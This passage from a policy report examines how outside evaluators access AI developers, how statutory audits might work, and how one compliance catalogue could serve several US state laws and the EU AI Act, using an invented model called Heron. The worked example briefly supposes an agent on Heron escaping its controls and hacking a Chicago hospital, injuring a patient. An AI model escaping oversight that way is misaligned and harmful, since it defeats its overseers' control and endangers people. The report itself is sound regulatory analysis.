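| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to treat METR like colleagues | Apollo may talk freely only with approved staff |
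| Veto over publication | None | None for Transluce, which controls its own report |
| Redactions | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Comment on redactions | Allowed, including whether they were justified | Allowed, including how they affected the conclusions |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access", but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to that. Transluce's staff have six weeks of access to a handful of models and may read the models' raw reasoning. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who complained that none of the assessors could read the company's internal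 Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but OpenAI does not allow it to publish the results. The public will therefore learn nothing from the pilot about internal models, which outsiders have the fewest other ways to study. OpenAI's board committee on safety will receive the full findings.

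The other restriction, according to Apollo's account quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), is that Apollo can't publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that her team switched off a monitor for a week. Apollo can publish this if it can confirm it from the logs. If it has no access to those logs, it must ask OpenAI to confirm an embarrassing fact about itself. The rule keeps rumours and misunderstandings out of the reports. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose that and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, but readers can't do much if they learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

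Anthropic's terms are better on paper, and the first results show both their value and their limits. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outside checks should reveal this kind of disagreement about a threshold in a company's own policy.

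The companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk freely but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR also describes Anthropic's right to redact as covering any non-public information, which is broader than the categories in the October announcement. The report and the announcement may describe different agreements, but readers should go by the terms stated in each report.

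*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an earlier METR review, was conducted under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers had seen only the company's internal Risk Report, so they had little confidential information to reveal. Deeper access tends to make conclusions better founded but harder for outsiders to check, so the public has to rely more on the evaluator's reputation. METR eased this problem by publishing a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

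### Could these reports serve as statutory audits?

As they stand, Apollo's and Transluce's reviews of OpenAI would probably not meet Illinois's audit requirement, mainly because their scope is too narrow. An Illinois auditor must cover the developer's compliance as a whole. Apollo will investigate whether OpenAI's models try to undermine their own controls, and Transluce will review how well OpenAI tests for deception and similar behaviour. Neither will check whether OpenAI protected its model weights as promised, filed its incident reports on time or updated its framework.

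METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* comes closer in form to a standard technical report. It assessed companies rather than single models, and METR designed it to be repeated periodically whether or not a company releases anything. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model and to non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. But the report was still about risk, and METR could disclose non-public facts only with the companies' approval.

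Developers' control over access is another difficulty. If OpenAI turns down a request from Transluce, Transluce can appeal to executives and then to the board committee, and it will publicly report what it asked for and what it got. Accountants follow a firmer rule, under which an auditor must qualify her opinion or refuse to give one if a client withholds material evidence. An embedded evaluator acting as a statutory auditor would need the same freedom, and the developer would need to know in advance that refusing access would lead to a qualified opinion or none.

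Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is sensible for a security hole that criminals could exploit, but makes much less sense for a broken promise. A company that skipped a required test in March did not comply then, even if it fixed its procedures in June.

*Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explained that METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything. METR's position has since changed, but becoming a statutory auditor would create a new conflict of interest. METR publishes a template for safety frameworks, and if a company adopted it, METR would be judging compliance with rules it had drafted and might hesitate to call one of them too vague to audit.

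It would be better for the statutory auditor to use evaluators' reports as evidence. The auditor would confirm that an evaluator was independent and had enough access, read its unredacted findings, and rely on them for the technical questions. She would still have to examine everything else herself. This would avoid repeating expensive tests and leave one person responsible for the opinion.

### Who will do the audits, and who will pay?

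Few people can do this work. METR appears in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes, which suggests that the list of credible evaluators is short. MultiState estimated that Illinois's start date would give the field about a year and a half to build up its expertise, of which barely 13 months remain.

Apollo's pilot needs six people for four months, or two person-years. If ten developers each needed an audit of that size every year, the total would be 20 person-years, which is little work for the accounting profession but a lot for a handful of small nonprofits. Much of a compliance audit doesn't require rare skills, though. Any competent auditor can check whether two managers approved a request or whether an incident report went out within 72 hours. Only some questions, such as whether the developer ran the test it committed to in its framework, need someone who understands frontier models.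 Large professional firms could do the routine part and bring in specialists for the rest. Anthropic already uses the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator alongside SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks.

Strict independence rules make the shortage worse, because the people who best understand how a developer trains its models have often worked for one or hope to. OpenAI's protocols provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which are milder than a ban and seem a fair compromise for individuals. Organisational conflicts are harder to resolve. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's work looks more like a contract to help OpenAI than an independent assessment, which seems fair because the main readers of the work will be OpenAI's own researchers.

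The older problem is that auditors depend on fees from the companies they audit, which gives them a reason not to upset those companies. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron before it collapsed in 2001, had earned more from Enron for consulting and other work than for the audit. US law now bars auditors of listed companies from selling their audit clients most kinds of consulting, and a public board inspects the auditors' work, but companies still pay for their own audits.

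One remedy is for evaluators to take no payment from developers. Transluce accepts none from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies provide access and free use of their models. Donors pay instead, and METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. An unpaid evaluator still depends on the company for access, which it may lose if it upsets the company. Illinois also could not safely base a permanent legal duty on donations, because donors can stop giving and some have strong views about AI that a developer might reasonably object to.

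Another remedy is to let the company pay for the audit but not choose the auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, in a study published in 2013. Normally each factory picked and paid its own auditor. In the experiment, some factories instead got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that others might repeat the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied with the limits, and the factories went on to pollute less. The study tested the changes together, so it doesn't show which mattered most. Checking an AI developer's safeguards is also much harder than measuring smoke, and repeating the checks would cost far more.

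Even so, this is the most promising model for frontier AI. Illinois already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering its law, so it could collect an audit fee in a similar way. It would have to amend the Act, which leaves developers to hire their own auditors. Random assignment would also achieve little with only two or three qualified auditors to choose from. In the meantime, Illinois could require every audit summary to state who chose the auditor, how much the company paid the auditor that year for all work, and which requests for access the company refused.

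## When a report written for one law counts under another

A developer that reports to California, New York, Illinois and the EU can save work by copying the same text, such as test results, into all four reports, which requires no one's permission. It would save more if one authority accepted a report written for another as meeting its own requirement, which lawyers call substituted compliance. That requires a legal rule, and there are fewer such rules than the similarity of the laws would suggest.

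The state laws, by contrast, each provide that their duties are cumulative, so they add to a company's duties under other laws rather than replace them. A developer can't comply with New York's law by showing that it has already sent everything to the AI Office, unless New York's law contains an exception that applies.

### Five premises

The argument that one catalogue of reports could satisfy all four laws rests on five premises:

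1. The laws cover the same models.
2. They deal with the same risks.
3. Reports fall due at the same moments.
4. The same people may read them.
5. Authorities accept documents that a company wrote for another purpose.

| Premise | Among the three states | Between the states and the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Same models | Holds | Holds in part |
| Same risks | Holds | Holds in part |
| Same moments | Holds in part | Holds in part |
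| Same readers | Holds in part | Fails |
| Documents for another purpose | Holds in part | Mostly fails |

California, New York and Illinois use the same training-compute threshold to decide which models are covered, and the EU's lower threshold also covers many smaller models. But nothing requires the states to keep their thresholds the same. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) requires the state's Department of Technology to consider thresholds in international standards and federal law when it makes its yearly recommendations. New York and Illinois don't have to adopt any change California makes. If California raised its threshold to 10^27 operations, a model trained with half that amount would need a transparency report in the other two states but not in California.

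CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that state and international rules largely agree on how to govern frontier AI but diverge on what to govern. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) cites a comparison by Gomez and colleagues that found no direct EU counterpart to either "catastrophic risk" or "critical safety incident". A developer can cover every risk on both lists in one analysis, but it still needs separate conclusions for each law. For example, a finding that the risk of cyberattacks is acceptable under the EU Code does not settle whether a single attack could cause $1 billion in damage.

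Release reports are due at about the same time under the different laws. The states want the transparency report by deployment, and the AI Office normally wants the Model Report by the time the model reaches the market. However, *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) notes that signatories of the EU Code must also confirm their safety framework at least two weeks before the model reaches the market. Incident deadlines differ much more. Even registration statements will be due on different schedules, because Illinois requires a new one every year and New York every two years.

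The states also differ slightly on what counts as deployment. California and New York exclude access given mainly for "developing or evaluating" a model, and Illinois also excludes access given mainly for "researching" one. If a company gives a new model only to a university group that studies how it stores facts, the group is researching the model but arguably not developing or evaluating it. The company might therefore owe a transparency report in California and New York but not in Illinois.

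The states require developers to publish frameworks and transparency reports, while the EU's Model Report goes to the AI Office almost unredacted. Publishing the whole Model Report could reveal trade secrets and help attackers, but sending the AI Office only the public system card would leave out much of what the Code requires.

The states' confidential channels don't solve this problem. California and New York exempt incident reports and internal-use reports from their public-records laws, and California also exempts whistleblowers' reports, but neither exemption mentions a risk report like the EU's. If a company attached its full Model Report to a quarterly summary to save time, a journalist could argue that the attachment was a public record, and the company would have to look for protection elsewhere in the law. New York's exemption is even less reliable because, in the amending bill,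 it refers to internal-use reports under section 1421, although the duty to send them is in section 1422. The mismatch may come from copying California's law, where the exemption cites the section that contains the duty.

A developer can handle most differences between laws in models, risks and timing by following the strictest rule everywhere. It can treat every model as covered, assess every listed risk and file by the earliest deadline. This doesn't resolve differences in who the report is for, because a public report is not a stricter version of a confidential one. Writing a better document also can't make an authority accept it, since acceptance depends on the legal routes described below.

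### System cards as transparency reports

All three states let a developer publish the contents of its transparency report in a larger document, "including a system card or model card". The company's reason for writing the document doesn't matter, and the word "including" allows other kinds of document. A developer could publish a redacted version of its EU Model Report, add basic items such as supported languages, and use the result as its transparency report in California. This is the clearest way for a document written for the EU to meet a state requirement. Safety frameworks need no such clause, since a company can publish one framework that covers both EU and state requirements, as METR's template tries to do.

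The clause changes only where the information may appear. A system card without a release date still lacks a required item.

In Illinois, a system card could also break the rule on format even if it contains everything the Act requires. The Act lists the basic items in one paragraph and the four risk summaries in another, and a third paragraph requires those summaries to be machine-readable. The system-card clause covers only the paragraphs that list the contents. The Act doesn't define "machine-readable". Software can extract text from most PDF files, so a PDF might qualify, but the stated purpose is to help people verify claims about models, which suggests something more structured, such as a data file of test scores.

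### Federal incident rules in place of state ones

Each state also lets a developer follow a federal rule on incident reports instead of the state's own. The state agency first designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document with reporting standards at least substantially equivalent to the state's. The developer then declares that it will follow that document. The table compares the details.

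| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency's role | May designate by regulation | May designate by regulation | Must designate qualifying documents on its website |
| Federal document must require outside audits | No | No | Yes |
| What the developer can replace | Duties in the section on incidents | Duty to report incidents | Duties under the whole Act, as far as the federal standards match |
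| Copies to the state | Not required | Required when the federal report goes out | Not required |

Morrison Foerster also identifies the audit condition as the main difference between Illinois and the other two states. That condition makes the Illinois route the hardest to open, but the route is potentially the most useful because a developer could use it for more than incident reports. New York's route saves the least work because a developer can write to the federal standard but still has to file in New York.

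Substitution can also make a developer's position worse. Suppose a federal rule required a report within 48 hours, and a company declared in California and New York that it would follow that rule. A report filed after 60 hours would meet New York's usual 72-hour deadline and California's 15-day deadline, but it would miss the federal one, which is itself a violation of both state laws. The same would apply to voluntary federal guidance, which a state could in effect make binding on any company that chose to rely on it.

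New York and Illinois cannot yet have a designation in force, because their laws take effect on 1 January 2027. California has had the power to make one since January 2026, but the most obvious candidate, a federal law on reporting by frontier developers, was still a bill in September. The incident guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is another possibility if its reporting standards are strict enough. A European report cannot qualify in any of the three states, however thorough, because the procedure covers only federal documents.

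### The legal effect of the EU Code

The EU AI Act gives a provider of a general-purpose model three ways to show that it complies. It can follow the Code, though signing the Code does not create a legal presumption of compliance. Once European standards bodies have written harmonised standards for these models, it can follow those instead, which will create that presumption for whatever the standards cover. A provider that does neither must show the Commission that it has "alternative adequate means of compliance".

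Signing still has practical benefits. Under its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission focuses its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code, and it may take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. Companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter, so each needed another way to show compliance with the obligations covered by the chapters it didn't sign. The guidelines suggest a gap analysis, in which a company compares its own measures with those in the Code.

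An American document has the best chance of being used in the EU as part of a gap analysis. A company that hasn't signed the EU's code of practice could submit its Californian safety framework and system card, then explain how it handles anything they leave out, such as harmful manipulation. The Commission could use them as evidence, but complying with SB 53 would not in itself count as complying with the AI Act.

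### Proposals for wider recognition

Some companies and lawmakers have wanted much more. In August 2025, while SB 53 was still a bill, OpenAI's *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation* recommended that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU Code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, from the newsletter nomadsvagabonds, called the request "regulatory arbitrage", an attempt to escape strict rules by choosing weaker ones.

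That is too harsh on the Code, which requires more than SB 53 in most respects. But a developer can sign the Code without following it, and the most informative documents under the Code go to the AI Office in confidence. Californians might have lost the public reports that were the main point of their law. The federal option was even weaker, because an agreement that lets an agency test a model may not require the company to publish a framework or report incidents. SB 53 became law without either option.

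The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a bill introduced in February 2026, would have protected developers from liability for deaths and other critical harms that they had not caused intentionally or recklessly, provided they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer with a similar protocol could instead have qualified by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety requirements or by making a testing agreement with a federal agency. Complying with another state's similar framework would also have counted. The law that Illinois enacted in July contains neither the liability protection nor the option to qualify through the EU's requirements.

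### Federal preemption

Congress could make much of this unnecessary by preempting, or overriding, the state laws. Preemption removes a state's requirement, whereas under substituted compliance the state keeps it and accepts another way of meeting it.

The federal government has tried several ways to limit state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. An executive order that December directed the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states with AI laws it considered onerous. By June 2026 the administration's effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), an advocacy group that wants Congress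 to act, points out that a lawsuit can challenge only one state law at a time and that the challengers must prove each law unconstitutional.

In March 2026, the White House proposed a legislative framework to Congress that it wanted enacted by the end of the year, the law firm Proskauer reports. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would preempt state laws on model development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft does too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considers the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thinks its broad preemption would make it harmful on balance.

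In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that it went to House committees on 23 July, and it was still pending there in September. A summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) describes penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day and a role for independent verification organisations. The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers over catastrophic risk. The word "new" suggests that existing state laws might survive, but companies and states would probably go to court over this. If the bill passed and left the state laws in force, its independent verifiers might help it meet Illinois's audit condition. A single federal report could then replace several state ones.

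For now, a developer should prepare to comply with all three state laws. Even without preemption, SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body.

### The Hiroshima reporting framework

One common report already exists. In 2023 the G7 countries agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, as part of the Hiroshima Process. A year later, Partnership on AI's *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency* compared this code with seven other policy frameworks and found that they generally called for documentation but gave little detail about its form or contents. It urged the G7 to be more specific. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, launched a questionnaire based on the code. Companies describe how they identify risks, protect their models, handle incidents and label AI-generated content, among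 other things, and the OECD publishes their answers.

An OECD analysis that September covered reports from 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. This shows that competitors from several countries will answer the same questions in public, at least when the questions are undemanding. But the OECD does not verify the answers, and companies choose whether to take part and how much to reveal.

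All answers to the questionnaire are public, which avoids the problem of different readers but means companies have to leave out whatever they consider confidential. The questionnaire also covers a company's general practices. An answer written in April can't include test results for a model released in October, so it can't replace that model's transparency report or Model Report. The answers would be more useful as a source for a safety framework, whose standard topics include how the company uses international standards. None of the three state laws treats a Hiroshima report as compliance.

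### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is a good test of whether a catalogue could work beyond the four laws. Developers of AI systems trained with at least 10^26 operations must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and have arrangements to monitor and respond to safety incidents. They submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Large foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a local representative, who handles this filing.

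The Korean compute threshold resembles those in other laws, but the duty applies to systems rather than models, and the government's detailed rules add conditions about how advanced a system is and how serious its effects could be. The law also addresses fundamental rights, which makes it closer to the EU's approach than to the American definition of catastrophic risk. A developer could reuse its account of the model, its test results and much of its safety framework, but it would still need a Korean filing that applied Korean definitions. The incentive to do this well is modest, because the maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least a year.

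Most other countries would currently add little to the catalogue. Schwab and colleagues mapped 20 jurisdictions that host no frontier developer and found that only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions legally required model developers to evaluate their models.

### Whether harmonisation is worth having

The usual argument for common reports is that they reduce the burden of compliance. For a company with over $500 million in revenue, the burden that matters is on its safety staff's time, since it can easily afford the lawyers' fees. The people who can explain a strange test result are often the ones who ran the test, so rewording the explanation for another authority takes them away from further testing.

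Comparability is a better argument, and Partnership on AI makes it for models from different countries.

Common reports may not emerge on their own. Schwab and colleagues relay Christoph's argument that companies can cheaply vary their documents by market even when they sell the same model everywhere. A developer could give European authorities a full risk assessment and disclose only the minimum elsewhere. Iradukunda, by contrast, argues that the EU Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so maintaining a less safe version for other markets would be too expensive. Both can be right, because safeguards built for Europe may protect people in Illinois even if officials there never see the evidence that they work.

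Harmonisation has lowered some requirements without preventing states from raising others, which partly supports critics who fear that everyone will converge on the weakest rule. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later ones from $30 million to $3 million. But New York kept a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California's, and Illinois later copied most of the common text and added audits. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that "Harmonization does not mean freezing safety requirements in place," as quoted in CX Today's *OpenAI’s Push on Regulation Could Change How CX Teams Buy and Govern*.

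A less obvious danger is that states will copy each other's mistakes. The three state laws define a critical safety incident identically, so an event that falls outside one law's definition falls outside all three. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face hack to EU authorities, but California's officials judged it to be below their threshold, so it could have been missed under all three state laws. Four authorities that ask somewhat different questions are less likely to all overlook the same problem.

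Reusing a report can also repeat a company's mistakes in several jurisdictions. Kyrychenko and colleagues warn that one act can bring penalties under several laws at once. A developer that makes a misleading claim about catastrophic risk in a report it uses everywhere could face a penalty in each of the three states as well as a European fine.

The facts best suited to harmonisation are those that every authority needs in the same form, such as the model's exact version, its test results, and when an incident began and was discovered. Authorities should remain free to ask further questions and reach their own conclusions. If New York's office used its power to add reporting requirements, for instance by asking what happened after an incident, a developer with a shared set of facts could answer in a short supplement. Other authorities could then judge whether to ask for the same information.

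## A shared catalogue worked through for one model release

A developer can keep the facts that every authority needs in one place and assemble its reports from there. The example below follows an invented developer and its new model, Heron, through 2028, the first year all four laws apply in full.

### One record for each fact

In February 2028, testers find that Heron can solve 62 of 150 hacking challenges that would each take an expert about eight hours. That result belongs in the system card, the EU Model Report and the next summary of internal-use risk. It also determines which tier of the company's safety framework applies to Heron. The company records the figure once in the catalogue and uses that record for every report, so that several people don't each copy it into a different document, perhaps from different drafts.

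| Field | Heron's hacking result |
|---|---|
| Fact | Solved 62 of 150 eight-hour challenges: 41% (95% interval 33–49%) |
| Model version | Build of 14 February 2028, with safeguards off |
| Date | Tests ran from 15 to 18 February |
| Owner | Head of cyber testing |
| Evidence | Test logs and marking software |
| Confidentiality | Score public; method for regulators; working attacks restricted |
| Reason for withholding | Public safety |
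| Used in | System card, Model Report, internal-use summary |

The owner is a named person who answers for the record, so she is also the obvious person to sign an attestation about it. The evidence field lets an auditor trace the figure back to the logs instead of taking it on trust.

Legal conclusions need a separate record for each law, because the definitions of risk differ.

### Who sees which version

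Printing the whole catalogue as one report would be a mistake. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, draw on long experience of corporate sustainability reporting and argue that readers need different information because they make different decisions. A benchmark score may help a researcher or customer, but it is unlikely to mean much to an investor or policymaker. They also want companies to use the same topics, methods and formats from year to year, which is much easier when the reports come from one set of records.

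Each record needs one of three confidentiality levels, or a different level for each of its parts:

- **Public:** anyone may read it. Most test scores and an outline of the safeguards belong here.
- **Regulator-only:** an authority receives it in confidence, as with incident reports and most of the Model Report.
- **Restricted:** only named people may read it, perhaps only on the company's premises. Working attack code and the details of how the company vets its staff belong here.

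The record should name the authorities that may see each part, because authorities have different access rights and the label "regulator-only" does not distinguish between them. The AI Office receives the Model Report with almost no redactions. In Illinois, the company sends officials a redacted copy of the audit report, and the Illinois General Assembly's text allows redactions even in a copy they request. The auditor sees the unredacted material, but the company may require her to read it on site and may limit her notes.

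It should also give the reason for withholding anything, since the states require published documents to explain their redactions. A developer that notes the reason when it creates the record doesn't have to reconstruct it on release day.

### Updates and old versions

Some reports, such as the quarterly summaries, are due on set dates, and others are due after an event, such as a release or an incident. The hardest trigger to notice is a change in the evidence behind a report the company has already sent. According to Samwald and colleagues, even giving a model more computing power during use can be a reason to update its Model Report under the EU Code.

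A catalogue helps here because each record lists the reports that use it. When the developer gives Heron new tools, the software can flag every test result from before the change and every report that relies on any of those results. A person still has to decide whether the change is material.

Nobody should be able to overwrite a record. Each correction creates a new version marked with the date, author and reason, and each report stays tied to the versions it used. An official who asks in 2030 what the company knew on the day of Heron's release can then get an exact answer. The version history would also supply most of the changelog the Code requires. The law firm Freshfields notes that signatories must also control the quality of their model documentation and protect it from unintended alteration.

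The laws set different periods for keeping documents. Incident records under the Code, for instance, are kept for at least five years from the date of the incident or the document, whichever is later, while model documentation is kept for ten years. Storage is cheap, so the simplest policy is to keep every document for the longest period that applies to any of them.

### Which reports each law needs

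In the table below, "required" means the law or Code calls for the report. "Accepted" means the report can meet a duty to produce a different report. A "useful" report can supply evidence or text, and an "irrelevant" one plays no real part in compliance.

| Report | California (SB 53) | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure statement | Irrelevant | Required every two years | Required every year | Irrelevant |
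| Transparency report | Required | Required | Required, partly machine-readable | Useful |
| Model card or system card | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Useful |
| Model documentation | Useful | Useful | Useful | Required |
| Training-data summary | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Required |
| Safety framework | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Model Report | Accepted, if published with the basic items added | Same | Same | Required |
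| Evaluation report | Useful | Useful | Useful | Required, within the Model Report |
| Validation report | Useful | Useful | Useful | Useful |
| Internal-use report | Required | Required | Required | Useful |
| Incident report | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Audit report | Useful | Useful | Required | Useful |
| Attestation | Useful | Useful | Required, as the lead auditor's signature | Useful |

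Only the safety framework and the incident report are required in all four columns. The training-data summary is irrelevant to SB 53, although California asks for something similar under AB 2013.

The New York State Legislature's text requires the disclosure statement to give the developer's business names, its main address and New York offices, its owners and three contacts. A private company must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or has done so in the past five years. A publicly traded company has to name only holders of 50% or more, so it will usually have no owners to name.

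The developer must renew the statement early if the model changes owner or the information changes materially. Illinois requires nearly the same contents, and early renewal under the same conditions. If Heron's developer sold a 6% stake to a new investor, it would probably have to file again in both states.

### Heron's year

The filing dates rest on these assumptions:

- The laws are the same in 2028 as in December 2026, and no federal law overrides them.
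- The developer is private, earns over $500 million a year and has signed the whole EU Code.
- It releases Heron in all four places on the same day.
- Using Heron internally does not count as placing it on the European market.
- In 2027 the company told the Commission, as Article 52 of the AI Act requires, that Heron would cross the compute threshold.
- It sends internal-use summaries on the last working day of each quarter.
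- No authority asks for anything extra.

Staff start using Heron on 10 January. The company confirms a revised safety framework on 29 February, two weeks before the release, which is the latest the Code allows. Heron goes on sale on 14 March.

At 9 a.m. on 11 April, the company learns that an agent running on Heron has escaped its controls and broken into the computers of a Chicago hospital. A patient has been hurt and some equipment is still failing. This is a critical safety incident in all three states, because the company lost control of a frontier model and someone was injured. It is also a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code, assuming the AI Office expects reports of incidents abroad. The company sends every authority a first report on 13 April and resolves the incident on 1 June.

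On 13 June it gives Heron new tools for working unattended for days, which its framework treats as a substantial modification. The Illinois auditor delivers her report on 2 October.

| Latest date in 2028 | Document | Recipient | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Renewed disclosure statement | Illinois Emergency Management Agency | 1 |
| 7 March | Revised safety framework, unredacted | AI Office | 1 |
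| 14 March | System card containing the transparency report | Website | 1 |
| 14 March | Model Report | AI Office | 1 |
| 14 March | Model documentation | Downstream providers | 1 |
| 14 March | Training-data summary | Website | 1 |
| 30 March | Revised safety framework, with reasons for the changes | Website | 1 |
| 31 March | Internal-use summary | California, New York and Illinois | 3 |
| 12 April | Emergency notice | Chicago police | 1 |
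| 14 April | Incident report | New York; Illinois agency and Attorney General | 3 |
| 16 April | Incident report | AI Office | 1 |
| 26 April | Incident report | California | 1 |
| 11 May | Incident update | AI Office | 1 |
| 17 May | Model Report, updated after the incident | AI Office | 1 |
| 13 June | New system card | Website | 1 |
| 13 June | Updated model documentation | Downstream providers | 1 |
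| 16 June | Model Report, updated for the new tools | AI Office | 1 |
| 30 June | Internal-use summary | California, New York and Illinois | 3 |
| 31 July | Final incident report | AI Office | 1 |
| 29 September | Internal-use summary | California, New York and Illinois | 3 |
| 1 November | Audit summary and redacted audit report | Website; Illinois agency and Attorney General | 3 |
| 29 December | Internal-use summary | California, New York and Illinois | 3 |

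That makes 34 deliveries. They don't include New York's disclosure statement, because the company filed it for the start of 2027 and doesn't have to renew it until the start of 2029. The May and June dates for the Model Report are based on assumed confirmation dates of 10 May and 9 June for those updates, because the Code gives the company five business days after confirming an update to hand it over.

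Several of these dates are later than one might expect. The states receive their first summary of Heron's internal use 81 days after staff began using the model and 17 days after the public could buy it. The voluntary standard by Delaney and colleagues would call for a report by 24 January. In June, the AI Office may not see the updated Model Report until three days after the company releases the new tools. A catalogue makes early filing easier but cannot require it.

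The least certain assumption is that internal use in Europe does not count. If a court decided that it did, the Model Report would be due on 10 January and the company would have to update it for the March release.

### Counting the documents

The catalogue reduces the number of documents that someone has to write, but not the number of deliveries. The next table compares it with the most wasteful approach, in which a company writes a separate document for each duty under each law. A redacted copy, or a data file with the same contents, counts as a version of a document, not a new one.

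| Documents in 2028 | Separate document for each duty | With the catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure statement | 1 | 1 |
| Safety framework | 5 | 1 |
| Internal-use summaries | 12 | 4 |
| Transparency reports and public summaries | 8 | 2 |
| Model Report and its two updates | 3 | 3 |
| Model documentation | 2 | 2 |
| Training-data summary | 1 | 1 |
| Emergency notice | 1 | 1 |
| First incident report | 4 | 1, plus four short annexes |
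| Later incident reports | 2 | 2 |
| Audit summary and audit report | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **41** | **20, plus four short annexes** |

The five frameworks in the first column are a public one for each of the three states, a public summary for the EU and the full text for the AI Office. The eight transparency documents are four in March and four in June, with one for each state and a public summary of the Model Report for the EU each time. The second column is based on the assumption that one system card can serve as all four documents each time.

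The drop from 41 documents to 20 overstates the catalogue's benefit, because no sensible company works the way the first column assumes. Most would publish one framework and one system card, and would send the same internal-use summary to all three states. A company that did only that would write 23 documents. Compared with that, the catalogue removes three incident reports and adds four annexes, which hardly justifies a new computer system.

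The better reason for a catalogue is that it reduces checking. Heron's hacking score appears in four of the 20 documents: the March system card, the first Model Report, the May update and the first internal-use summary. The company has to verify the score only once, and if it later turns out to be wrong, the company can find every copy within minutes.

### The duplication that remains

Most of the remaining duplication comes from the number of recipients. Twelve of the 34 deliveries are the same four internal-use summaries going to three states. Illinois also has the company send incident reports and the audit report to two offices. If the three states shared one electronic inbox, the year's deliveries would fall from 34 to 22, but the states would first have to agree on who could open it. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), limits access to internal-use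 reports to staff with a specific need to know, while New York's office may pass its summaries on to other government bodies.

Different deadlines cause less trouble. Heron's incident report is due on 14, 16 or 26 April, depending on the authority, and one form sent on 13 April meets all three. But California then receives a less complete account than it might have two weeks later, so the company should also send California its later findings.

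The forms differ too. Each state sets up its own channel for incident reports, and New York and Illinois each prescribe a form for the disclosure statement. If those two states adopted a common form, only the list of local offices would need to differ.

Some duplication occurs within a single regime. Under the EU Code, Heron's developer describes the model's architecture briefly in the Model Documentation Form, at a high level in the Model Report, and in detail in a file it keeps in case the AI Office asks for it. The file is separate from the Form because the transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025) leaves the extra documentation for models with systemic risk to the safety chapter. A catalogue can hold a short and a long description in one record, but someone has to revise both together or they will become inconsistent.

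### Formats and tools

A shared spreadsheet would be enough to start a catalogue, but a standard format would let authorities and auditors read the records with their own software. Several existing formats meet part of this need.

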